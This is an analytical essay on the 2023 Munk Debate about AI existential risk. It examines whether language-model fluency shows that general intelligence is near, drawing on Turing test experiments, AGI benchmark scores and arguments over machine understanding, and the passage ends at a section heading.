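# Does fluent language show that artificial general intelligence is near? Tegmark and Mitchell at the 2023 Munk Debate

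## The debate and the argument about timing

The Munk Debates are public debates that the Aurea Foundation, a Canadian charity, stages in Toronto. The debate on 22 June 2023 was about artificial intelligence (AI), and the resolution was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, used "existential threat" to mean one that could end human civilisation or set it back so far that it never recovers.

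Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for the resolution. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who now works on AI. Earlier that year, he had helped lead a public call to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against the resolution. Bengio and LeCun were old colleagues who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks.

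Much of the disagreement was about timing. Tegmark and Bengio thought machines might soon match or surpass human intelligence, in large part because chatbots had suddenly become fluent. Mitchell thought machines were nowhere near this, and LeCun didn't think chatbots would lead to it.

### The format and the vote

Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. The audience voted before and after the debate. At the start, 67% agreed with the resolution and 33% disagreed, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. These figures come from *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* by Karl von Wendt (2023), who was openly on the pro side.

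Then the voting application failed. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, saw no clear majority, and promised to email a ballot to every ticket holder. Von Wendt first reported a closing vote of 61% to 39%. The organisers' later tally was 64% to 36%, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a swing of three points and a win for the con side.

The three-point shift in the vote supports few conclusions. Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but that does not follow from a net shift of three points. If 13 of every 100 people had moved from yes to no and 10 from no to yes, the yes vote would still have gone from 67 to 64 percent, but 23 people would have changed their minds.

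The swing also doesn't show that the con side argued better. The yes side started with 67% of the vote, so it had more supporters to lose. If the two sides had been equally persuasive, and each had won over one in ten of the other's supporters, the yes vote would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3. It would have ended at 63.6%, which rounds to the 64% that the organisers scored as a con win.

Von Wendt noted that nobody knew how many people had answered the email. Even with a random sample of 500 people from the hall, chance alone could have moved the figure by about four points either way, and people who choose to return a ballot are unlikely to be a random sample. The safest reading is that most voters agreed with the resolution in both votes, before and after the debate. The vote doesn't show what the audience thought about timing, because the ballot did not ask about it.

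### Language models, the Turing test and general intelligence

The chatbots in dispute were large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a very large number of internal settings, and it learns from text. LeCun said in an interview before the debate that engineers train the system to predict the next word, then fine-tune it (train it further) to answer questions. The system writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. All four speakers had in mind GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. It could translate and could write both verse and working computer code.

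The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950. A judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably do so. In 2023, people often used "passing" more loosely, to mean that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a person. Fortune (2023) reported that Bengio said in May of that year that the latest language models already passed. Tegmark took the same view in his own interview, without citing a controlled experiment.

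Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks. Definitions differ on how broad the range must be and which people set the standard. Superhuman AI would exceed people at all or nearly all such tasks. The speakers moved rather freely between these ideas, which could confuse listeners. Von Wendt's account at first listed 10–50% as Bengio's probability of an existential risk. Bengio wrote in to correct this, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and that he had got it from a show of hands at a workshop of AI researchers.

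### What the four speakers expected

The speakers discussed timing most fully in interviews that Griffiths recorded with each of them before the debate. The Hub, a Canadian news site, published the interviews afterwards. None of the four was responding to another's interview.

Griffiths raised LeCun's comparison of current AI to the brain of a rat. Tegmark replied that rats cannot translate English into Chinese or turn a lullaby into a sonnet. "Rats have not mastered language," he said. The argument about timing rests on his next claim, that only three years earlier most AI researchers had wrongly thought that "mastering language and passing the Turing test was decades away". He gave no date of his own for superhuman AI, but said that many people expected it within two years, perhaps one. He also complained about people who admit that nobody knows when it will come but are still sure that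 it is far off.

Bengio was less sure of the date. He had changed his mind about the danger because of recent advances, which he saw as "just due to scaling up computing and data size" and not as scientific breakthroughs. If scaling alone could achieve so much, a few new ideas might achieve the rest. He did think new ideas were needed. Current systems reminded him of human intuition because they quickly produce answers that are generally good but sometimes completely wrong. They lacked what he called System 2, a psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. Researchers might find what was missing in a few years or it might take decades, but he thought preparation should start now "whether it's three years or 30 years".

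LeCun also believed that machines would one day match people, but he denied that LLMs would get them there, even if made larger, because "we're missing essential components for that". He bet that within five years, by mid-2028, other designs that could reason and plan would replace current LLMs. He expected progress in steps, starting with machines much less capable than people, rather than a day when someone switches on a superhuman system.

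He also explained the surprise differently. The public was startled because a product appeared overnight, but researchers had watched the same progress for years. To them it was conceptually "not particularly surprising", although very large models had some properties that were "somewhat unexpected". But in the same interview he recalled that Hinton had until recently placed human-level AI 50 or 100 years away and now thought it might be 20, so at least one very eminent researcher had been surprised.

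Accounts differ on how soon LeCun expected human-level AI. In his interview, Bengio counted him among the experts who thought that AI smarter than people could come in just a few years. The Canadian Press report of the debate, published by infonews.ca as *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI*, described him as believing that AI would surpass human intelligence, but not soon. He named no year in the interview.

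Mitchell did not think that language models could have the kind of knowledge people have. People learn how the world works by acting on it from infancy, she said, and much of what they learn never gets into words. Language models have no such experience because "they only are passively trained on language." She said the systems impress us so much because people project intelligence and goals onto anything that converses with them, which makes it very hard not to see a talking machine as thinking. Asked about a future in which AI takes over human decisions, she gave no number of years either, but said that she did not expect AI to become capable or autonomous enough in any near future and saw no evidence that it would.

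### What they argued on stage

The speakers took much the same positions on stage. The next day, the economist Joshua Gans wrote in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had taken Bengio completely by surprise. Mitchell, he wrote, thought superintelligent machines would not come soon because being part of a biological and social world matters to intelligence. The Canadian Press quoted her as saying that AI still lacks fundamental aspects "of what it is to understand the world". *Munk Debate on AI*, a blog post from October 2025, also quotes her urging people to acknowledge the advances without going on to "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI".

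Mitchell apparently did not directly answer the point about the Turing test. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, Bengio said in his opening statement that GPT-4 had passed the test. Later someone, probably Tegmark, called for humility about forecasts because researchers had failed to foresee that machines would pass. The summary includes no reply from Mitchell to either remark, but it is crude and leaves many speakers unnamed, so it could have omitted a brief one.

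The order of the summary suggests that Mitchell herself brought up the failed forecasts of researchers in the 1950s and 1960s, who had wrongly expected superintelligent machines. So both sides appealed to the poor record of prediction in AI, though Mitchell cited people who expected too much too early and Tegmark cited people who expected too little.

None of this could settle the resolution, which contained no date and did not mention language models. The resolution would be true even if AI research posed an existential threat only 60 years from now, through a method nobody has yet invented. LeCun could have accepted a short timeline without changing his position, because he argued that engineers would make the machines safe. Bengio would have been as worried about a threat 20 years away as about one three years away. Mitchell relied on timing more than the other three did, but she also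 had other arguments, including that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would have the common sense to see what people wanted.

The speakers also understood the word "threat" differently. According to *Munk Debate on AI*, Tegmark said his side was arguing only that the risk was "not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk negligible. These claims are compatible. When LeCun set out his plans for safe AI, Bengio took them as an admission that there was a problem to solve. LeCun seems to have meant that the problem would be solved, so there was no threat.

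### The argument in four steps

The argument about timing deserves a hearing apart from all that. Nobody set it out formally in Toronto, but Tegmark's remarks, with some help from Bengio's, come to this:

1. Machines have mastered language.
2. Mastering language is a large part of general intelligence.
3. Experts expected machines to master language much later than they did.
4. So the rest of general intelligence may also come sooner than experts expect.

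Mitchell accepts premise 1 only in the sense that the systems communicate in human language. She denies it if "mastered" also means understanding what the words are about. She mainly disputes premise 2. In her view, most of intelligence is knowledge of things and people that never gets written down, and a machine could write perfect prose while having little of that knowledge.

LeCun accepts premise 1, and spoke of "enormous progress in natural language understanding". He rejects premise 2 because he thinks fluent systems lack reasoning and planning, which he considers essential components. He also disputes premise 3 as a description of people in his own field. He need not reject the conclusion, since he could hold that human-level AI will arrive early by another route and that ChatGPT is no evidence of it.

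Bengio was on Tegmark's side but granted much of what the opponents said. He thought the machines lacked deliberate reasoning, so he considered premise 2 only partly true. As he put it, "part of the equation we've figured out". After the recent advances, he could no longer rule out that the rest would come soon.

Premises 1 and 2 concern how much is left to do. If language is most of general intelligence and machines have it, little remains. Premise 3 concerns how far to trust anyone's estimate of what remains. Even if Mitchell were entirely right about what language models lack, the experts would still have misjudged the one milestone that Tegmark named. That would be a reason to be less confident in forecasts, including the forecast that general intelligence is not near. It would not show that the next error must be in the same direction, which is why the conclusion includes the word "may".

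## What passing the Turing test shows about general intelligence

Tegmark spoke of mastering language and passing the Turing test as one achievement. Passing the test is easier to check, because researchers have now run it with GPT-4 and several later models. The results bear directly on premise 1, that machines had mastered language by June 2023. They support premise 2 only if passing is good evidence of general intelligence, and most of the dispute is about whether it is.

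### The imitation game

In Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is the woman. The man pretends to be her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026, *Who are you?*). Most modern versions leave out gender, and a person and a machine each try to convince the judge that they are the human.

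Turing offered this game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, explain that he considered it a broad test of intelligence because the interrogator could raise any subject, from love to mathematics. He argued that if people could not tell the two players apart, they would have no grounds for calling only one of them intelligent.

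Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, separate from the test itself. Many writers have nonetheless treated it as the pass mark, so that a machine passes by fooling 30% of its judges. That would be a lenient standard, since a judge who is right 70% of the time is clearly doing better than chance.

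### Whether GPT-4 had passed by June 2023

At the time of the Toronto debate, no controlled experiment had shown a machine passing the Turing test. The best evidence was an online game. In *Human or Not?*, Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) describe how their company, AI21 Labs, let the public chat with a stranger for two minutes and then guess whether it was a person or a bot. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month. Each side usually sent four or five messages of at most 100 characters.

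Players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against bots. On average they could still tell the difference, since they took real people for people 73% of the time and bots for people 40% of the time. The designers had also given the bots a lot of help, including invented life stories, local news and instructions to make spelling mistakes. The bots ran on several models, including GPT-4, but Jannai and colleagues give no separate figure for it.

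The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen gave their judges up to five minutes with a single partner. They also added a baseline that the game had lacked, a 1960s chatbot called ELIZA that follows simple rules. If judges often take ELIZA for a person, they are careless or easily fooled, and a modern system's success means less. Judges took GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games with the best prompt (the written instructions that tell a model how to behave) and in 6% with the worst. They took ELIZA for a person in 22% of games, and real people in 66%. ELIZA beat GPT-3.5, partly because some judges thought ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI. Jones and Bergen called the result ambiguous.

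Jones and Bergen then ran a stricter experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). They recruited 500 people, assigned them to roles at random and registered their hypotheses in advance. After five minutes, judges judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. The version of GPT-4 dated from 13 June 2023, nine days before the debate.

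Tegmark and Bengio claimed more than the evidence then showed, but later evidence partly supported them. That month's version of GPT-4 could pass a short test with one partner if it had a good enough prompt, though judges still judged real people to be human more often. GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4, so the test is a crude measure of progress towards AGI.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

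A 50% pass mark is hard to interpret when the judge talks to a single partner, because the pass rate depends on the judges' general attitude as well as on the machine. Suspicious judges will call many people machines, and trusting judges will let almost anything pass. Turing's three-player form removes this problem. The judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time, knows that there is one of each, and has to name the person. Trusting both players doesn't help the machine, because the judge must still reject one of them. A judge who cannot tell them apart can only guess, so the machine will win half the games.

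A win rate below 50% for the machine means judges pick out the person more often than not. A rate well above 50% means they notice a difference but misjudge which one is human.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report a study that they first circulated in 2025. They had 126 students and 158 online participants play about a thousand games of up to five minutes. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%, and ELIZA, a weak opponent, in 23%. The judges weren't just guessing, because they picked the real person over ELIZA about three times in four.

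Winning 73% of its games doesn't mean that GPT-4.5 was more human than the people it played against. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each player with their own idea of how people and AI systems write, and that the model fitted their idea of a person better. Its prompt also told it to be an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, while the human players had no such instructions. Without the persona, when the prompt mainly told the models to convince the judge that they were human, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%.

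Because five minutes is short, the pair repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. It won 59% of its games, LLaMa again won 56%, and ELIZA fell to 17%. In the three-player form, judges had spotted older language models more than 90% of the time. The only evidence that the GPT-4 of June 2023 passed therefore comes from the easier, two-player form.

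A test in Finland in May 2026 used longer games and a language with much less training text. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail. After games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges correctly identified the person, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but only two of the 23 judgements that relied on it were correct. The sample was small, however, and 17 right out of 33 is compatible with a true accuracy of anything from about 35% to 69%. The experimenters also told the model how long the human's answer was, which removed one possible clue.

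Wellyanto and colleagues tested a system on a harder task, impersonating a particular person to judges who were that person's friends and coworkers. The judges chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, but 20 rounds are too few to tell whether they did better than chance.

### Imitation, credulity and the freedom to ask anything

At the Toronto debate, Mitchell attributed the impression that chatbots make to people's habit of projecting a mind onto whatever talks to them. *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, her later public conversation with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, calls this habit the ELIZA effect, because people in the 1960s felt that even the chatbot ELIZA understood them. If the habit explained the Turing test results, the test would mostly measure how gullible the judges were.

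The three-player results count against the idea that the judges were gullible. Gullible judges would believe both players and have to guess, so they would pick the machine as the human about 50% of the time, not 73%, and would pick ELIZA about 50% of the time as well.

The charge that the test measures imitation is much stronger. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with and without the persona, so a difference in general intelligence cannot explain why the persona doubled its win rate. Not knowing something was among the best clues that a player was human, so a machine may have to hide knowledge to pass. A system far more capable than any person could fail by answering too well. In the Finnish test, the role instructions ChatGPT wrote for itself included the line "Your aim is not to appear intelligent or helpful".

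Turing's defenders reply that a judge may ask about anything, and that a machine cannot keep up a conversation about chess or physics for long without knowing some chess or physics. This is a good argument in principle, but in practice few judges asked such questions. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In their 2024 experiment, judges who asked about logic or mathematics were right 78% of the time, although they may just have been better judges.

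Narayanan tests each new chatbot with a question that would have revealed more than small talk. He plays rock-paper-scissors with it, lets it go first, picks whatever beats its choice, and then asks how he keeps winning. Almost none of the chatbots realized that he won because he went second. A typical answer was that he must be good at reading robot minds.

Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model showed a similar weakness. It knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. They conclude that the Turing test shows whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social group, not how intelligent it is in general. Bergen has moved toward a similar view. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," he said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

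Mitchell's further argument would apply even to a much better test. Language models have passed the bar exam, but this doesn't show that they can do everything else we expect of a person who passes it. An exam needs to sample only a few of a person's abilities because the rest usually come with them, but we can't assume that of a machine. Premise 2 rests on the same assumption, which holds for people: someone who writes fluent, well-informed prose can almost always also plan a trip and remember last week's conversation.

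### Fluency among ten abilities

One way to test the assumption is to measure the other abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. Its co-authors include Tegmark, Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models.

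Hendrycks and colleagues based their definition of AGI on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. They took ten broad abilities from the theory, adapted the human tests for machines and gave each ability ten points. Under this definition, a system that scores all 100 points would be an AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
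|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

On these figures, premise 1 was only partly true in 2023. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but lost points on reading long documents, identifying the letters in words, and proofreading. By 2025, GPT-5 scored all ten points.

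The evidence supports premise 2 less well. Over half of GPT-4's 27 points came from general knowledge and from reading and writing. It scored nothing for reasoning about new problems, which covers deduction, planning and working out what other people believe. LeCun and Bengio had said that roughly these abilities were missing. The zeros for sight and hearing are weaker evidence, because Hendrycks and colleagues treated GPT-4 as a text-only system. Without those two categories, it would still have earned only 34% of the available points.

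The total depends heavily on the weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights would be reasonable. If general knowledge and reading and writing together counted for half of the score instead of a fifth, GPT-4 would get 43% and GPT-5 71%. Whether someone prefers those weights depends on whether they think language is most of intelligence, which Mitchell disputes. Choosing the weights therefore means taking a position on premise 2, so the total can't be used to settle it. The separate scores are more useful because they show that GPT-4's reasoning is weaker than its fluency, whatever the weights.

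*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds two criticisms. The psychological theory is older than the dispute about AI, but the adaptation of the tests, the weighting and the certification of results all involve discretionary choices that need to be disclosed. The definition also doesn't make clear whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it. This is a serious omission, because the prompt made the difference between passing and failing in the Turing test results.

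Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against relying on the total score. A system could score 90% and still be unable to store any new long-term memories, which would severely limit its usefulness for many purposes. Developers partly compensate by giving a model a very large amount of text to work with at once, such as all the code for a program. This is expensive, and the authors think it fails for work that builds up over days or weeks. The total rose 30 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in about two years, but none of those points were for storing memories.

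### Paid work and open-ended tasks

The AGI score covers basic mental abilities and isn't meant to directly predict which jobs AI can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects in which evaluators consider the agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, when GPT-5 received its AGI score of 57%, the best agent scored 2.5% on the index, so systems that could pass for people in conversation could rarely complete these projects to a professional standard.

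That changed quickly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best system still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects. But the professionals specialized in different trades, and hardly any single person could match all of them, so a score of 100% would be a much higher standard than matching one well-educated adult.

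Progress has also been uneven across kinds of task. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a formal proof or run tests on code, so developers can have a model practise such tasks millions of times and reward every success. Nobody can automatically check whether a design suits a client or whether a research question is worth asking. Freelance projects often need that kind of judgement, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% suggests that AI is improving fast at open-ended work as well, though the gap can still widen if it is improving faster at checkable work.

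GPT-4's fluency in 2023 was good evidence that it had absorbed a great deal of human knowledge, but only weak evidence that it had the other abilities that make up general intelligence. Within three and a half years, later systems made up much of the shortfall in mathematics, reasoning and paid work. AI systems gained those abilities after they could already write well, which suggests that learning language was not most of the work needed to reach general intelligence.

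## Whether fluent language requires understanding

Mitchell rejects premise 2 because she thinks fluent machines lack understanding, and LeCun rejects it because he thinks they cannot reason or plan. If either is right, a machine could master language and still lack most of what general intelligence requires.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, admit that humanlike understanding has no rigorous definition. They take it to consist of concepts, meaning mental models of things, events and oneself, joined by knowledge of what causes what. They draw an analogy with astronomy. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well by adding circles to circles, but his model explained very little. Newton explained their motion by gravity, so his theory also covers newly discovered comets. The question is whether LLMs have anything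 like Newton's kind of model or only a very large version of Ptolemy's.

Researchers are almost evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 people in the field, 51% of whom agreed that such a model could in principle do so "in some non-trivial sense".

### Mitchell's argument and the replies

In her interview with The Hub, Mitchell argued that people see a mind in anything that talks, that they never write down much of what they know, and that language models learn passively, from text. She concluded that the models lack the knowledge that understanding requires.

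Her remark about seeing minds applies to experts as well as the public. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) repeated a complaint that the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in 1976 about programmers who name a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then half believe that it does. McDermott advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. Mitchell thinks the names of tests mislead people in the same way. When a program beats people on a "reading comprehension" test, journalists write headlines saying that computers read better than people do.

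People's bias towards seeing minds makes a chatbot's charm poor evidence that it understands, but the bias doesn't show that the chatbot has no mind. People also attribute thoughts to each other, and they are usually right.

Mitchell and Krakauer give a tickle as an example of knowledge that never gets into words. An LLM can use the word correctly, but it connects the word only to other words, while a person connects it to a sensation. Mitchell gave a more practical example in her conversation with Narayanan. Engineers in the 1980s interviewed doctors and other professionals, turned their answers into rules, and expected the resulting "expert systems" to replace the professionals. But the experts couldn't put much of what they knew into words.

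That case is less damaging to LLMs than it looks, because the engineers needed experts to state their knowledge as rules, whereas an LLM picks up patterns from what people write about other things. Hardly anyone writes down how close to stand to a stranger, but plenty of stories describe somebody standing too close. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further in 2023 and said that a network trained to predict text accurately is learning "a world model". Mitchell quotes him in her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, and concedes that language, at the scale on which models now train, captures an enormous amount about the physical and social worlds.

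Tegmark worked on this question soon after the debate. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of thousands of places and recorded the network's internal activity as it processed each name. They used some of the places to fit a probe, a simple linear formula that converts this activity into a latitude and longitude, and tested it on the others. The probe's estimates for those places were roughly correct. The same method recovered dates for historical figures, artworks and news headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

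This is good evidence that a model trained on text learns more than which words go together, but much weaker evidence of understanding. Gurnee and Tegmark supplied the true coordinates when they fitted the probe, so its success shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it to answer questions. A map is also static, and knowing where Lyon and Geneva are isn't enough to predict what will happen to traffic if a tunnel closes. Finally, the positions of cities are well documented, while Mitchell was talking about things that nobody documents.

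Mitchell's premise about passive learning has held up less well than her others. It had some force in 2023, because people separate causes from coincidences by acting. A child who flips the switch learns more about the lamp than one who only watches it come on. But developers have since trained models on images as well as text, and by trial and error on programs and proofs that a computer can check. They also let models use tools, so that a model can write a program, run it and rewrite it if it crashes. This lets the model intervene in the world, though only in a small and orderly part of it. Mitchell now writes that ChatGPT and similar programs "are not simply language models". Her remaining objection is that they have no body, no drive to find things out, and no stake in what happens.

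Her conclusion goes further than her premises, which support the claim that LLMs know the world differently from people but don't show that LLMs know too little to do what people do. Mitchell and Krakauer left open the possibility that LLMs could know enough, asking whether huge systems of correlations might produce abilities "functionally equivalent to human understanding", or even a new, nonhuman kind of understanding.

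### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, divide command of language into two abilities. Much of the confusion comes from treating them as one. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, a grasp of the situation and some idea of what other people are thinking. The human brain handles the two largely in separate networks, and some people who have lost almost all their language after brain damage can still do arithmetic or play chess. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues judged that LLMs were very good at the formal part and inconsistent at the functional part.

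Grammatical, natural-sounding prose therefore requires rather little understanding. Conversation is a harder case, and Mitchell's earlier view of it is awkward for her position. In 2021, she listed carrying on a conversation and walking down a crowded sidewalk among the hardest challenges for machines, because people do both with skills they are hardly aware of. ChatGPT, released the next year, could carry on a conversation, so either a good conversation takes less common sense than she thought, or the models have more of it than she allows.

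If conversation takes little common sense, Mitchell is right that fluency is weak evidence of understanding. But in that case she was wrong about which tasks need understanding, and everyone should be more cautious about claiming that AI can't do some other task because it needs understanding.

### LeCun's argument

Ten months before the debate, Browning and LeCun's *AI and the limits of language* started from a different position than Mitchell's. It accepted that LLMs have some genuine understanding but called it shallow, like that of a student who has picked up the jargon. Browning and LeCun attributed this shallowness to language itself, because every way of representing information leaves something out. A musical score, for example, contains neither the sound of a recording nor the skill to play the piece. They argued that language represents discrete objects and their relations well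 but is bad at representing irregular shapes, the workings of a machine, or the movements a surfer needs to stay on a wave.

Language is a limited medium, but people manage with it because they use their own knowledge of the world to interpret it. "The box was in the pen" makes sense to someone who knows how big boxes, playpens and ink pens are. An LLM has to work out the meaning from the surrounding words. So, they concluded, "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence".

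Their examples of this shallowness are out of date. They wrote that an LLM could explain long division without being able to do it, and that its memory went back about a paragraph. Hendrycks and colleagues found that by 2025 GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, which included long documents. Neither failing was a permanent result of learning from words, unless later training on something other than words fixed it.

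At the debate, LeCun concentrated on reasoning and planning, and he has since explained more precisely what he thinks LLMs lack. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he defines a world model as something that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. Someone who has to get a sofa through a narrow door uses a world model to imagine tipping it, turning it and taking its legs off, and to predict which sequence will work. LeCun calls this planning, which means choosing a result and then searching for actions that lead to it. A pure LLM only predicts the next word and doesn't search.

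LeCun also explains why the method that works for text fails for video. A model can give each word a probability of coming next because the number of words is limited, but nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a film. He proposes that the system instead predict a simplified description that leaves out unpredictable details, much as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. This might give a machine some of the physical knowledge that Mitchell says is missing from text. It would not satisfy her 2021 account of intelligence, in which emotions, desires and a sense of self are closely connected to the rest of intelligence.

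The weak point in LeCun's argument is the word "pure". He says that some systems now have an LLM produce many lines of reasoning while a second network rates them and picks the best, and that these "are no longer pure LLMs". That describes the engineering fairly, but Tegmark's argument never depended on the systems being pure LLMs. If adding search and a judge to an LLM supplies much of the missing reasoning, the field needed a smaller change than LeCun suggested in Toronto, and Bengio's guess that a few new ideas might be enough looks more plausible.

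LeCun had not softened his view by April 2026, when he told an audience at Brown University that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

If understanding is more than good output, a test has to look at how a system reaches its answers. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case in which a high score turned out to mean almost nothing. For each question, the machine had to choose which of two statements fitted an argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The two statements were that car theft is a felony and that it is not. The first fits, because otherwise the example would have nothing to do with felons.

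BERT, an early language model, did nearly as well as people on these questions. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements helped predict the right answer. When they rewrote the questions to remove this clue, BERT's accuracy fell to roughly chance. Researchers call this reliance on clues shortcut learning, and Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that larger models find shortcuts too subtle for people to notice.

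One way to detect a shortcut is to change a problem in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. Mitchell's 2026 essay describes Apple researchers adding irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size. A solver that has learned to use every number will subtract the five and answer 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals.

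Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people and GPT models on letter puzzles with altered alphabets. In an ordinary letter puzzle, "a b c" becomes "a b d", and the solver has to say what "j k l" becomes. The answer is "j k m", because the rule replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. If d and m trade places in the alphabet, the same rule turns "a b c" into "a b m" and "j k l" into "j k d". Anyone who still answers "j k m" has used the familiar alphabet or copied the m. On puzzles of this type, people did about as well with altered alphabets as with the normal one, while the GPT models did much worse with the altered ones.

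In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued instead that the models understood the analogy but were bad at counting along an unfamiliar alphabet. They showed that GPT-4 could solve such problems when it could write and run code. This is a reasonable defence of the model's grasp of analogy, but it doesn't explain why people could solve the problems without code.

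Mitchell's group also works with puzzles that contain no words. In ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, the solver sees a few small grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, by Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), groups puzzles of this kind under 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with several variations on each. A solver that understands a concept should be able to solve every variation on it. In a follow-up that year, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev found that people solved 91% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 33%.

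The gap in scores lasted until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3-preview scored 76% on the original benchmark, by then called ARC-AGI, and 88% when it used far more computing power. So Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), a team that included Mitchell, asked reasoning models for the rule they had used as well as the answer. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, they report that some models matched people's accuracy when given the grids as text. But the models' stated rules captured the intended idea far less often than people's did, and often relied on surface features of the grids. When the models were given the grids as images, their accuracy dropped sharply, although many of their rules were right.

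This is the best evidence for Mitchell's view that the machines do not think as we do, though the rule a model states may not be the one it followed. Her position is also weaker than it was in 2023, when her group could cite puzzles that the machines couldn't solve.

### Whether missing understanding means missing ability

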